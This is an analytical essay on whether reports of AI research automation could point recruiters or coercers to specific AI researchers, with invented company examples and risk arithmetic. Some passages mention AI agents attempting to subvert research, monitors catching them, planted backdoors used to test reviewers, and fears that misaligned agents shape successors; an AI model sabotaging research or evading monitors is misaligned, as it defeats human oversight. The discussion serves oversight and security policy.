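# How reports on automated AI research can expose researchers to recruitment or coercion

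## The concern and the steps it depends on

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of building and improving AI systems, including thinking up and ranking research ideas, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), which proposes metrics for this automation, describes a range from models that only suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. The leading companies have moved a good way along that range. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) cites that figure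 and calls on governments to demand more such disclosures. Alan Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, co-wrote both papers.

An automation report is any account of how much of a company's research AI does, or how much faster the research goes as a result. It can be public, like a company blog post, or confidential, like a filing that only a regulator sees. Policy researchers want these reports to be more detailed. One objection is that a report showing which group of researchers gains most from AI might also show a competitor or a foreign intelligence service whom to hire, bribe or threaten.

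### Why outsiders want the reports

The policy case rests on a feedback loop. AI systems that get better at research act as extra research staff and help produce better AI systems, which add still more research capacity. In the September paper, Chan and colleagues call the extreme outcome an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Whether the loop would speed up or die out once AI did all the research depends largely on the returns to research effort, which they write as *r*. If *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the artificial workforce grows, and progress fades. If it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on limited historical data. To improve these estimates, researchers would need to know how companies split their spending between people, computing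 power for experiments and computing power for AI workers, which only the companies know.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It warns of "major strategic surprise" if research speeds up in secret inside a few companies and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems begin to act in the world. Outsiders currently depend on what the companies choose to release, and the law requires little more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. But according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026), neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what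 developers should disclose about those models.

One of the main questions in the March paper by Chan and colleagues is whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up research that makes models more capable. If it does not, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards. A company-wide average cannot answer this question, but comparing, say, the safety team with the team that runs the first and largest stage of training might help. That is a good reason to ask for team-level figures, but the objection is specifically to those figures.

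### Knowledge that stays in people's heads

The objection assumes that a few employees know something a rival could not easily get from a document. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, gives the best account of why that might be so. It covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of such advances.

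Some of these insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. Others fit into a few sentences, and some exist only in the minds of a few researchers. Even an insight that takes little explaining can be important. The attention mechanism is central to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, yet it is simple enough that someone could have revealed it in a conversation at a party.

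A document gives a rival the method as it stood at the time of writing. The person who developed the method can also answer questions about it and probably remembers what the team tried before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include knowing what does not work in their working notion of an insight, and researchers seem least likely to write up failed attempts. Monitoring a large training run can also involve rules of thumb and interventions on the fly, according to Chan and colleagues in the March paper. An engineer who has dealt with problems in several runs has a feel for this work that a manual is unlikely to convey in full.

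Such knowledge also remains useful for later models, while a thief who copies a finished model gets only that model. The RAND study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. A rival who had learned the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

Automation might make individual researchers more valuable before it makes them less valuable. In the March paper, Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete, because AI multiplies what each person can do, and they think the gap between the best researchers and the rest could widen. But know-how loses its value over time, and some techniques give an advantage for only weeks before other laboratories overtake them or find them independently.

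### The five steps

The concern is a chain of five claims. An invented company, Corvane, with 1,500 research staff, can stand in for the real ones.

1. A report singles out a team. *Corvane publishes a table in which AI makes the thirty people who keep its training runs stable four times faster, against one and a half times for the company as a whole.*
2. Outsiders can name the team's members. *A reader of the table goes through conference papers and online career profiles and cuts the candidate set, meaning the people who might hold the knowledge, from 1,500 to thirty-five.*
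3. Someone approaches or pressures them. *A man who presents himself as a consultant offers one engineer $2,000 for an hour's call about trends in the industry.*
4. Some comply. *The engineer takes the call, then another, and by the third she is explaining how her group rescues a run that has started to go wrong.*
5. The rival gains something it lacked. *A laboratory abroad, which has plenty of chips but keeps losing long runs, adopts the procedure and saves itself months of failed attempts.*

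The consultant's offer is an approach, which is a first contact meant to recruit someone, whether openly, under a false identity or through an intermediary. By the third call, the engineer has become an insider, someone who misuses access their employer legitimately gave them.

The concern fails if any of the five claims is false, or if the same thing would have happened without the report. The risk added by publication is the probability of the whole sequence with the report in circulation minus the probability without it. Suppose the laboratory had already drawn up its thirty-five names from the career profiles. The loss to Corvane would still be real, and possibly grave, but the table would have contributed almost nothing to it. This is plausible, since the March paper notes that outsiders can gather headcounts and hiring trends from sources such as LinkedIn.

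Compliance may not be the weakest step, although it looks like it. If each of the thirty engineers had only a 5% probability of agreeing to talk, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. These numbers are made up, and assuming independence favors the recruiter. But each person who refuses may alert the company, which limits how many people a recruiter can approach. With three attempts instead of thirty, the chance falls to about 14%, so a recruiter who can risk only three has to choose them well, which is why a shortlist would be worth having.

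The opening claim is weaker than it looks, because a high figure can have different causes. The stability group may have found a better way of working with AI, or its work may be mostly routine coding, which AI does well anyway. In the second case, the thirty engineers know little that a rival needs. A rival might even do better to look for the team with the *smallest* gain, because human judgement may still be scarce there.

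Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training recipe is valuable to a rival only if the rival has the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. This rules out most of the world as direct users, but not the actors people worry about most. A thief without those resources could also sell the recipe to someone who has them.

### Hiring, foreign recruitment and coercion

Recruitment by a competitor is usually lawful. Researchers change jobs and take their skills with them, and legal trouble tends to begin with trade secrets and confidential files. The boundary can be hard to see in this field. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that former employees may not recognise that what they know is proprietary. Still, if a report leads a competitor to make a researcher a better offer, the old employer loses and the researcher probably gains, and it is not obvious that the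 public has any stake.

Recruitment by a foreign state can look the same at the outset, as with a well-paid post under a talent-recruitment programme. It can also be covert, in which case the state may prefer the researcher to stay in their job and keep supplying material. Some targets never learn that anyone has recruited them. In what intelligence officers call elicitation, someone steers a friendly technical conversation towards what they want to know, and AI researchers, who work in a culture of open discussion, may be easy to draw out. "Compliance" in the fourth step therefore has to include people who do not know they are complying. Governments have reason to take an interest. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider collecting intelligence on research automation inside foreign companies, though they mean intelligence on the progress of automation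 and do not propose recruiting anyone's staff.

Coercion is pressure on a person, directly or through relatives, by threat, blackmail, surveillance or harm. Adversaries can create the grounds for a threat themselves rather than rely on an old secret. The RAND study describes adversaries who talk someone into a small favour, then reveal that it was a serious and perhaps illegal breach, and threaten exposure unless the person keeps cooperating. Coercion is also an exception to the rule that the concern ends if any one step fails, because a researcher who receives threats against her family has already been harmed, even if she refuses and the rival learns nothing.

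### Who has raised the concern

Many authors worry that disclosure will help the wrong people, but they seldom mean that it will help someone find an employee to recruit or coerce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists privacy, security and trade secrets among the interests that transparency can damage, and it describes the privacy problem as the exposure of personal information. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google withholds specific numbers to protect trade secrets and to reduce the risk that outsiders could use them to work out security weaknesses. Both works deal with transparency about AI in general.

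Work on automating AI research comes a little closer to this concern. In the March paper, Chan and colleagues say that commercial sensitivity or individual privacy could justify showing some metrics only to auditors or key government officials. They rate data on the number, seniority and performance of researchers as moderately to highly sensitive, but the harms they cite are public criticism of salaries, awkwardness between colleagues and the exposure of research strategy. Charnock and colleagues want developers to state roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior they are. They treat the identities of those employees as a sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties, but do not argue that the employees would become targets.

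The RAND study consulted twenty experts, and the workshop participants among them consistently ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, as the top threat. The study describes adversaries who might track and approach specific employees, and it says that research conferences and the small size of the field would help them. This is expert judgement about what is feasible, not a count of incidents, and the study does not appear to consider automation reports as a source of names.

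None of these works connects the two halves of the argument, so the claim that an automation report could steer recruiters or blackmailers towards particular staff is an inference from related arguments, though someone may well have made it elsewhere. One judgement in the March paper seems to count against the claim. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys of productivity gains, which could compare one team with another, as *low* in sensitivity because the answers are subjective and of limited use to competitors. They expect that some companies would publish good results voluntarily to attract recruits. But they were considering what a competitor could learn about the company from such a survey, while a recruiter would use it to decide where to start looking.

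## What current and proposed reports say about teams

The concern starts with a report that singles out a team. Most figures in the reports on research automation that Anthropic and OpenAI published in autumn 2026 describe the whole company, and the finest breakdown is by kind of task. Some proposals for fuller reports would break the figures down by team or line of research.

### Figures for whole companies

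In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. The post also covers how well the company oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and how it divides its computing power.

Anthropic rated the work on a six-level scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "AI leads", an agent completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the measured work was fully autonomous, and that in more than 90% of it, AI did at least large chunks under close human direction.

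Anthropic has much more detailed data than this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 entries, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

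A table of those 378 categories would be more useful to a recruiter than the 26% figure, because a rare kind of work might be done by only a handful of specialists. If each of the 1,500 researchers at Corvane, the invented company, did exactly one kind of work, each category would average about four people. In practice, researchers do several kinds of work, and a category such as debugging would include nearly all of them. Anthropic published only shares of the total.

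The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October, ahead of selling shares to the public, is just as broad. The headline figure in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) comes from this filing and covers the whole company's code. According to Pistillo and colleagues, an amended filing in November adds that the company may soon meet its own definition of research progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated".

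METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has looked more closely than any other outsider. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic between August and October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. These numbers are for the company as a whole.

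### Figures for research areas and kinds of task

METR saw more detailed evidence than it published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it. The list includes metrics on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (a later stage in which a model learns from rewards), as well as the computing power used for training in each domain. Lorica also lists staffing data and employee surveys. At least some of this evidence describes particular research areas, and an area such as pretraining nearly corresponds to a team.

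METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms of the work let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR was free to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

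Anthropic described the redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation doesn't mention staff. Still, cuts made to protect trade secrets would probably also remove most of what a recruiter could use, since the same breakdowns would help both competitors and recruiters.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gives more detailed results, broken down by category of research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Results by category might identify particular people. OpenAI also sorts tasks by length, which doesn't identify anyone in particular. In October its agents completed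 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

Whether a category identifies a team depends on how the company organises its work. Researchers in every group write and debug code. Serving models to many users at once is more specialised, and a large AI company is likely to have engineers who do little else, so an outsider could reasonably assume the 25% applies to them. Monitoring is in between, because a dedicated group may watch the largest runs while other researchers monitor their own small experiments.

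The lower of these two numbers, 25%, may be more useful to a recruiter because it suggests that the work still depends on people's expertise. But a low rate could have a more ordinary explanation, such as an unusually tangled codebase. Any rival that serves its own models also already knows that good serving engineers are hard to find.

Comparisons between companies could be more revealing. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's categories come from the same list of tasks that Anthropic used. If two companies reported on that list, and agents did far better at one kind of work at the first company than at the second, a reader might infer that someone at the first had worked out how to use them well, and would know which kind of specialist to look for. Nobody can make this comparison yet, because OpenAI publishes success rates and Anthropic publishes levels of automation, without a breakdown.

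One of OpenAI's figures describes spending by individual researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Colleagues could perhaps guess who spends the most, but outsiders get no name or team and cannot tell whether the spending reflects an outstanding researcher or an expensive experiment.

Other comparisons are too coarse to help a recruiter choose individuals. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that use of agents was growing faster among researchers than among the company's other teams. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) breaks results down by job function. It found more code per person, more sales per sales representative and more contracts processed, and that hiring managers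 now put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. A competitor might learn from this what kind of people to hire, but not which of Anthropic's employees to call.

### Named authors and interviewed staff

Some of the reports identify people through their bylines. The reference list in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* lists two authors for Anthropic's September post and two for Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of research automation that uses previously unreported internal data. One person worked on both. The employment study has four authors, and METR's outside assessment of Anthropic has four contributors. OpenAI put only the company's name on its two reports.

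The names in these reports are of limited use to someone who wants training secrets. The Anthropic researchers who published through the company's own institute measure research automation, and they may not know those secrets. Anthropic's securities filing also names people, because American rules require a prospectus to identify directors and senior executives, but those names were already public.

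Technical posts reveal more about who works on what. In the same reference list, OpenAI's post on monitoring its coding agents for misbehaviour has six named authors, and its post on a system that automatically reviews agents' actions has seven. Each byline ties a small group of people to a particular system, which none of the automation figures does. The companies would presumably publish such posts whatever they decided about automation reports, because researchers want credit for their work.

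These reports also draw on interviews with staff. METR spoke to roughly fifteen Anthropic employees, and its summary calls them only "relevant staff". *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists seventeen interviews for the employment study, along with personnel records, calendars, Slack threads and the scorecards that hiring managers fill in. A specific enough answer can identify an interviewee who isn't named. If an engineer explained how she rescued a particular training run, her colleagues would easily recognise her, and former colleagues at a rival might too.

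Stories about projects carry a similar risk. *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". If the people behind a project like that also publish a paper on it, a reader can match the story to the paper and find their names, which a percentage alone would not allow.

### The fourteen metrics

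In their March paper, Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics of research automation and its effects. Their main recommendation is that companies track these metrics, which does not always mean publishing the results.

Five of the fourteen measures have little to do with particular staff. Three test how well AI does on research tasks, how it compares on those tasks with people and with people who use AI, and how prone it is to misaligned behaviour. The fourth is the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance, and the fifth is computing's share of all research spending.

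Two more measures describe areas of work. One is the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches, in total and by task category. The other is how the company divides its computing power among research activities, which could also show a rival the company's priorities.

Another pair records defects in work that AI produced and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Counts of these would expose nobody, but Chan and colleagues also want a description of each subversion attempt, including the task and the circumstances, and a full description could identify a project. OpenAI already publishes some accounts of this kind. In one that Pistillo and colleagues quote, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a reviewer identified only as "a person" began the review three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

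The remaining five metrics have more room to single people out.

In **staff surveys**, researchers would estimate how much faster AI makes them at coding, designing experiments, analysing data and other tasks, and how many hours a week it saves. These results would be reported by task, much like OpenAI's. But the paper also proposes comparing safety with other teams, which would produce the kind of team-level figure that raises the concern. Chan and colleagues suggest open-ended questions as well. If a company published the free-text answers, they might be riskier than the percentages, since a researcher who describes how her week has changed may describe a job that only she has.

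The numbers could also mislead a recruiter. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the granularity of the questions, the framing, and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. A larger sample would make individuals harder to pick out, while finer questions put to small teams could make them easier to pick out. Chan and colleagues add that people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. The team reporting the largest gain may therefore just be the one that received the tool last.

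**Time allocation.** Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen, such as writing code, monitoring experiments or checking the output of AI tools. They would report only the median and mean across all researchers, which cannot identify a team. But the raw data would record what each researcher does all day, so a thief who obtained it could see who spends their time keeping training runs going. Chan and colleagues expect employees to have privacy concerns about the software, and think detailed breakdowns would also be more sensitive for the company.

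**Headcount and performance.** The paper explicitly proposes that companies report the number and seniority of researchers on each team, and how widely performance varies, as judged by goals met, code contributed, salaries or computing budgets. A headcount does not name anyone, but someone already compiling names could use it to check whether the list was complete. If Corvane reported thirty people in its stability group, a recruiter with twenty-two names would know that eight were missing.

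The performance data would show whether a few members stood far above the rest. A large company can safely publish a distribution with such a gap, but in a team of eight, the highest salary could identify one person. Computing budgets are also among the suggested measures, and OpenAI's figure of $23,000 a day is already a rough point on such a distribution, though it is drawn from all its researchers.

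The **high-stakes decisions** metric is a survey of how much AI contributed to choices such as launching a large training run or dividing computing power among teams. A company could collect the answers as part of the approval process. Only a few people approve such a run, so even anonymous answers would come from a very small group. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly sensitive because it would probably reveal strategy and how the company makes decisions.

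**Permission lists** set out which actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each one needs. They contain no figures about staff, but they show where a person's consent still matters. If Corvane's list required the head of training to approve any experiment on more than a thousand chips, a reader would learn whose approval or login was worth having. This adds little for the largest decisions, because outsiders already know who runs these companies. It might matter more for routine approvals lower down, such as permission to switch off monitoring for a test, where the person responsible is not a public figure.

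Most of these results might not become public. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, potentially as totals for the whole industry. They name four promising candidates: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power, and the share of spending that goes to computing. Staff surveys and headcounts are not among them, though companies would track both.

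### Automation levels for every kind of task

Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, want more detail for a different reason. They use "handoff" to mean companies gradually delegating AI research to AI agents, including review and major decisions, until no human is involved. They fear that misaligned agents could then shape their own successors. They propose that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence draw up a minimum standard of disclosure. Companies would report confidentially to government, in the public reports that state laws require, or both.

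Under this standard, a company would give an automation level for each task category and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag is there because an average can hide these worrying cases. Suppose Corvane has twenty lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads fifty of the two hundred tasks. The company-wide share is 25% whether AI leads two or three tasks in every line, or all ten tasks in five lines and none in the others. In the second case, five lines already run as closed loops, and people only supervise and approve.

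Company-wide shares therefore cannot do this, however accurate they are. But a flag could point to a very small group. If AI leads every task in a line of research, the few people who still supervise it may know how to make such a loop work, and a rival trying to automate its own research would want that knowledge. However, much of it is probably in the agents' instructions and software, which a spy could steal without recruiting anybody. The proposal does not specify in how much detail a company should describe a flagged line. "One line of reinforcement learning research" would reveal much less than a project's name.

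The level of detail in the task categories is also undecided. Pistillo and colleagues ask for "a standard taxonomy" but don't say how many categories it should have. A standard based on Anthropic's tree, for example, could use a few broad branches or all 378 of the finest categories.

Another proposed measure would test the automated monitors and human reviewers that check what AI agents do. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report how many got past both. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' displays. The group of human reviewers may be small. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them. An adversary would learn from a poor score that these reviewers miss things, which would give him a reason to look for an insider who could exploit that.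 Automation figures would not normally create this danger, which is different from the loss of research know-how.

The standard would also list the decisions that a company reserves for humans. Outsiders could trace the most consequential ones mostly to people they can already name, such as chief executives and chief scientists.

Pistillo and colleagues write that California's Government Operations Agency, in a report to the governor dated 16 November 2026, recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. If the state copied Anthropic's format, companies would have to publish or file shares for their research as a whole. If it adopted the Apollo version, they would have to give a level for each kind of task and flag closed loops. The choice of format probably matters more to staff than whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary.

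Some purposes don't need the finer version. The main concern in the workshop report by Toner and colleagues is that research could speed up in secret, and a good company-wide indicator might be enough to warn of that.

| Report or proposal | Finest level of detail | Are people named? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 post | Whole company in public; 378 task categories in the underlying data | Two authors |
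| Anthropic's securities filing, October 2026 | Whole company | Directors and senior executives |
| Wilmers and colleagues | Job function | Four authors |
| OpenAI, September 2026 report | Researchers compared with other teams | No individual authors |
| OpenAI, November 2026 report | Task category; daily spending of the heaviest users | No individual authors |
| METR | Whole company in public; research area in the evidence it saw | Four METR contributors |
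| Chan and colleagues (proposal) | Team, for headcount and some survey results | Names not requested |
| Pistillo and colleagues (proposal) | Task category, with flags on lines of research | Names not requested |
| California's Government Operations Agency (proposal) | Automation levels similar to Anthropic's | No request for names reported |

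## Identifying staff from public sources, and what a report adds

A recruiter cannot use a team-level figure without knowing who is on the team. The automation reports give hardly any names, so the recruiter would have to find them in other public material. Several research groups have used such material to map AI workforces in order to study migration, company value or the supply of talent. Their results also show how much a rival could learn this way and where it would make mistakes.

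### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

The most detailed of these studies is about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five research papers. Using February 2025 data from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific publications, they found publication records for 211 of them and past or present affiliations for 201. Outsiders could therefore trace at least part of the career of nine in ten authors within weeks of R1's release.

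The lists also partly show who did what. Thirty-one people appear on all five papers. The V3 paper lists 148 people in research and engineering separately from 30 data annotators and 17 people in business and compliance. The R1 paper marks 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors. That label narrows the list by nine-tenths, more than any figure in Anthropic's or OpenAI's automation reports could.

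But identifying staff this way produces errors. The R1 paper has two versions, and nine people are listed as authors in only one of them. The study places 15 authors at American institutions in 2025, including a children's hospital and a drug company. Its list of past American affiliations includes ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. These affiliations look like mix-ups between people with the same name, a common problem when a database stores Chinese names in Latin letters. If so, the study's count of 49 authors with American experience is probably too high.

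The study is also inconsistent about who was central. According to its text, four people, all in the group of 31, were core contributors to both the R1 paper and an earlier paper on coding. But in its list of that group, only one of the four is marked as a core contributor to R1. Errors like this matter little in a study of national talent pools, but they could lead a recruiter who can risk only a few approaches to waste one on the wrong person.

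The ten authors with a publication record but no known affiliation had published 4.4 works each on average, and Zegart and Johnston think they are probably junior. A map of staff built from publications will therefore be weakest for people who publish little, and some of them may be the engineers who look after training runs day to day.

In June 2026, the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) covered seven papers, up to the one on the V4 model of April 2026. The number of authors had grown to 356, with known affiliations for 271 of them, or 76%, compared with 90% a year earlier. The central group still had 31 members. Anyone who appears on all seven papers must also appear on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. However, the update used a stricter rule for counting authors, and it gives the group's earlier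 median citation count as roughly 700, where the original study has 501, so the membership may have changed slightly. Even so, a list of DeepSeek's most regular authors seems to have changed very little in a year.

The same approach works for American companies. Zegart and Johnston also collected citation data on the 265 authors listed on OpenAI's o1 system card. The Economist analysed 483 contributors to GPT-5, a list that includes marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers.

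### What career profiles show

Author lists miss people who do not publish, but many of them have a profile on LinkedIn or a similar site. The largest studies use databases of these profiles. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records in 58 countries. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, then counted moves between companies. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used a similar keyword method on 460 million American job records and identified about 1.2 million AI workers.

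Studies of this size are useful for seeing which companies hire from which, but they are a poor guide to any one laboratory. Li and colleagues included only companies with publicly traded shares, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted only moves within the United States, within Europe or within Southeast Asia, so a researcher's move from California to Beijing would not appear. They treated a job with no usable title or description as unrelated to AI. They also stopped at 2022 because the data on job moves gets worse after that year, and they warn that online profiles may cover companies and countries unevenly. These limits don't undermine a study of labour markets, but neither study tries to sort a company's researchers into teams, which a recruiter would need to make use of a team-level figure.

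Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, came closer to judging individuals. They wanted to know whether IT consultancies employ people who could do technical work on AI safety. Two reviewers rated 585 LinkedIn résumés by hand, and the team then tested keyword filters and language models against those ratings. The final method recognised 79% of the people the reviewers considered qualified and rejected 92.6% of the rest.

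That accuracy is enough to estimate totals but not to identify individuals in a large group. The 403 consultancies had about 3.27 million employees. A method that wrongly accepts 7.4% of unqualified people would, if applied directly to all of them, accept about 240,000. The study used statistical modelling to correct the total, estimating that 1,121 people were actually qualified (80% interval 252 to 3,165), but the modelling cannot show which of the accepted people are qualified.

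The method also failed badly on Anthropic, estimating that only nine of its 2,000 employees were machine-learning researchers. Schons and colleagues call this implausibly low. No language model had read the individual résumés of Anthropic's staff, they explain, so the estimate relied on keywords and on assumptions suited to consultancies, where such researchers are rare. The estimates for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were also too low, while OpenAI and Mistral had high counts. The error shows that ready-made methods can be unreliable, but it should not reassure Anthropic's staff much, because a rival interested in the company would start by assuming that it employs many researchers and would not make the same mistake.

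Public profiles do not identify all staff. Employees of Safe Superintelligence, a secretive AI company with an office in Tel Aviv, do not list it on LinkedIn, according to Calcalist's *Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B and doesn't want you to know*. Patents name inventors and could fill some gaps, but an application normally stays unpublished for eighteen months, and by then a training method may be common knowledge.

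### Whether companies still credit their staff

A company could make this harder by no longer naming the people who built its models, but at least four large developers published contributor lists in 2025 or 2026. The lists differ in how much they reveal.

OpenAI's published credits for o1 are among the most detailed. They separate 21 "foundational contributors" from 47 "core contributors" and a much longer list of others. Safety staff have their own headings, including safety research, safety infrastructure, evaluations, and internal and external red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Some of these groups have three or four members. In late 2024, anyone who read a figure about OpenAI's internal red team could have looked up its members' names in a minute.

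OpenAI's later *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two models whose weights anyone can download, lists names in a single alphabetical list, without teams or roles. This might reflect caution, or just a smaller project in which nobody saw a need for headings. Two documents are too few to show that OpenAI has a policy.

Chinese developers also vary in how they list contributors. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the company Zhipu AI, still lists 48 core contributors separately from the others. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists the contributors to a ByteDance model alphabetically by first name and notes that some names are aliases used inside the company. At least two names appear twice, and a reader cannot tell whether they belong to different people or were repeated by mistake. Aliases let staff recognise their own credit but make it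 much harder for a stranger to match the list to career profiles.

Since researchers want credit for their work, it is probably easier for a company to remove the headings than the names.

### What a report adds to a list of names

All this supports an argument against worrying about automation reports at all. The names are already public, and if a rival can compile the roster from them, keeping a team-level figure secret seems to protect nobody.

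A staff roster shows who works at a company, but a recruiter also needs to know whom to approach. A list of a thousand names is not much help to someone who can risk approaching only twenty of them. A report could therefore be dangerous without naming anyone, if it showed which group of staff to focus on. How dangerous it would be depends on how many names the recruiter had already ruled out.

An example with invented numbers makes this clearer. Tarnwell, a company somewhat smaller than Corvane, has 1,000 researchers in 40 teams of 25. One team has know-how that a rival wants, and all 25 of its members have it. Call them the holders. The rival can make 20 approaches. If it picks people at random from its candidate set, the number of holders it can expect to reach is

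approaches × holders ÷ size of the candidate set.

If the rival knows only who works at Tarnwell, it has to pick the 20 people it approaches from a research staff of 1,000, of whom 25 are holders. It can expect to reach 20 × 25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 holders. If papers and career profiles narrow the field to four teams, or 100 people, the expected number rises to 5. If Tarnwell then publishes a report that singles out the right team, only the 25 holders are left to pick from, so all 20 people approached are holders.

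The report caused only part of the 40-fold increase from 0.5 to 20. Public sources had already raised the figure tenfold, to 5. The report then multiplied it by 4, which is the size of the candidate set before publication divided by its size afterwards. If a former employee had already told the rival which team mattered, the report would not have changed the figure.

A holder who is approached may refuse. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one holder cooperates, if each holder approached has a 5% chance of agreeing, the same invented figure used for Corvane's engineers.

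| What the rival knows | Candidate set | Holders among the 20 people approached | Chance that at least one holder cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works at Tarnwell | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Which four teams are likely | 100 | 5 | 22% |
| Which team it is | 25 | 20 | 64% |

By this measure the report multiplies the risk by about 2.9 instead of 4, because a rival that needs only one helper gains less from each extra holder it reaches. That is still a large increase, and it would be larger in relative terms if holders were less likely to agree.

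A rough check using the accuracy that Schons and colleagues measured suggests that public sources could narrow a thousand people to about a hundred. In a search for one team of 25 among Tarnwell's 1,000 researchers, a method that accurate would find about 20 of the members and wrongly include about 72 other people. Twenty random picks from this list of 92 would reach an average of 4.3 holders, close to the 5 in the example. However, Schons and colleagues were separating qualified researchers from the rest of a consultancy's staff. Telling one research team from another is probably harder, since their members describe their work in much the same words. On the other hand, a determined rival would combine profiles with papers and talk to people in the field.

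### Where the factor of four fails

The example assumes that the rival can sort its hundred names by team. If it cannot, learning which team matters does not shorten the list. Credits like those for o1 would make the sorting easy, unlike a single alphabetical list. The report and the roster are therefore dangerous mainly in combination, and a company that publishes detailed figures alongside detailed credits takes more risk than a reader would infer from either document alone.

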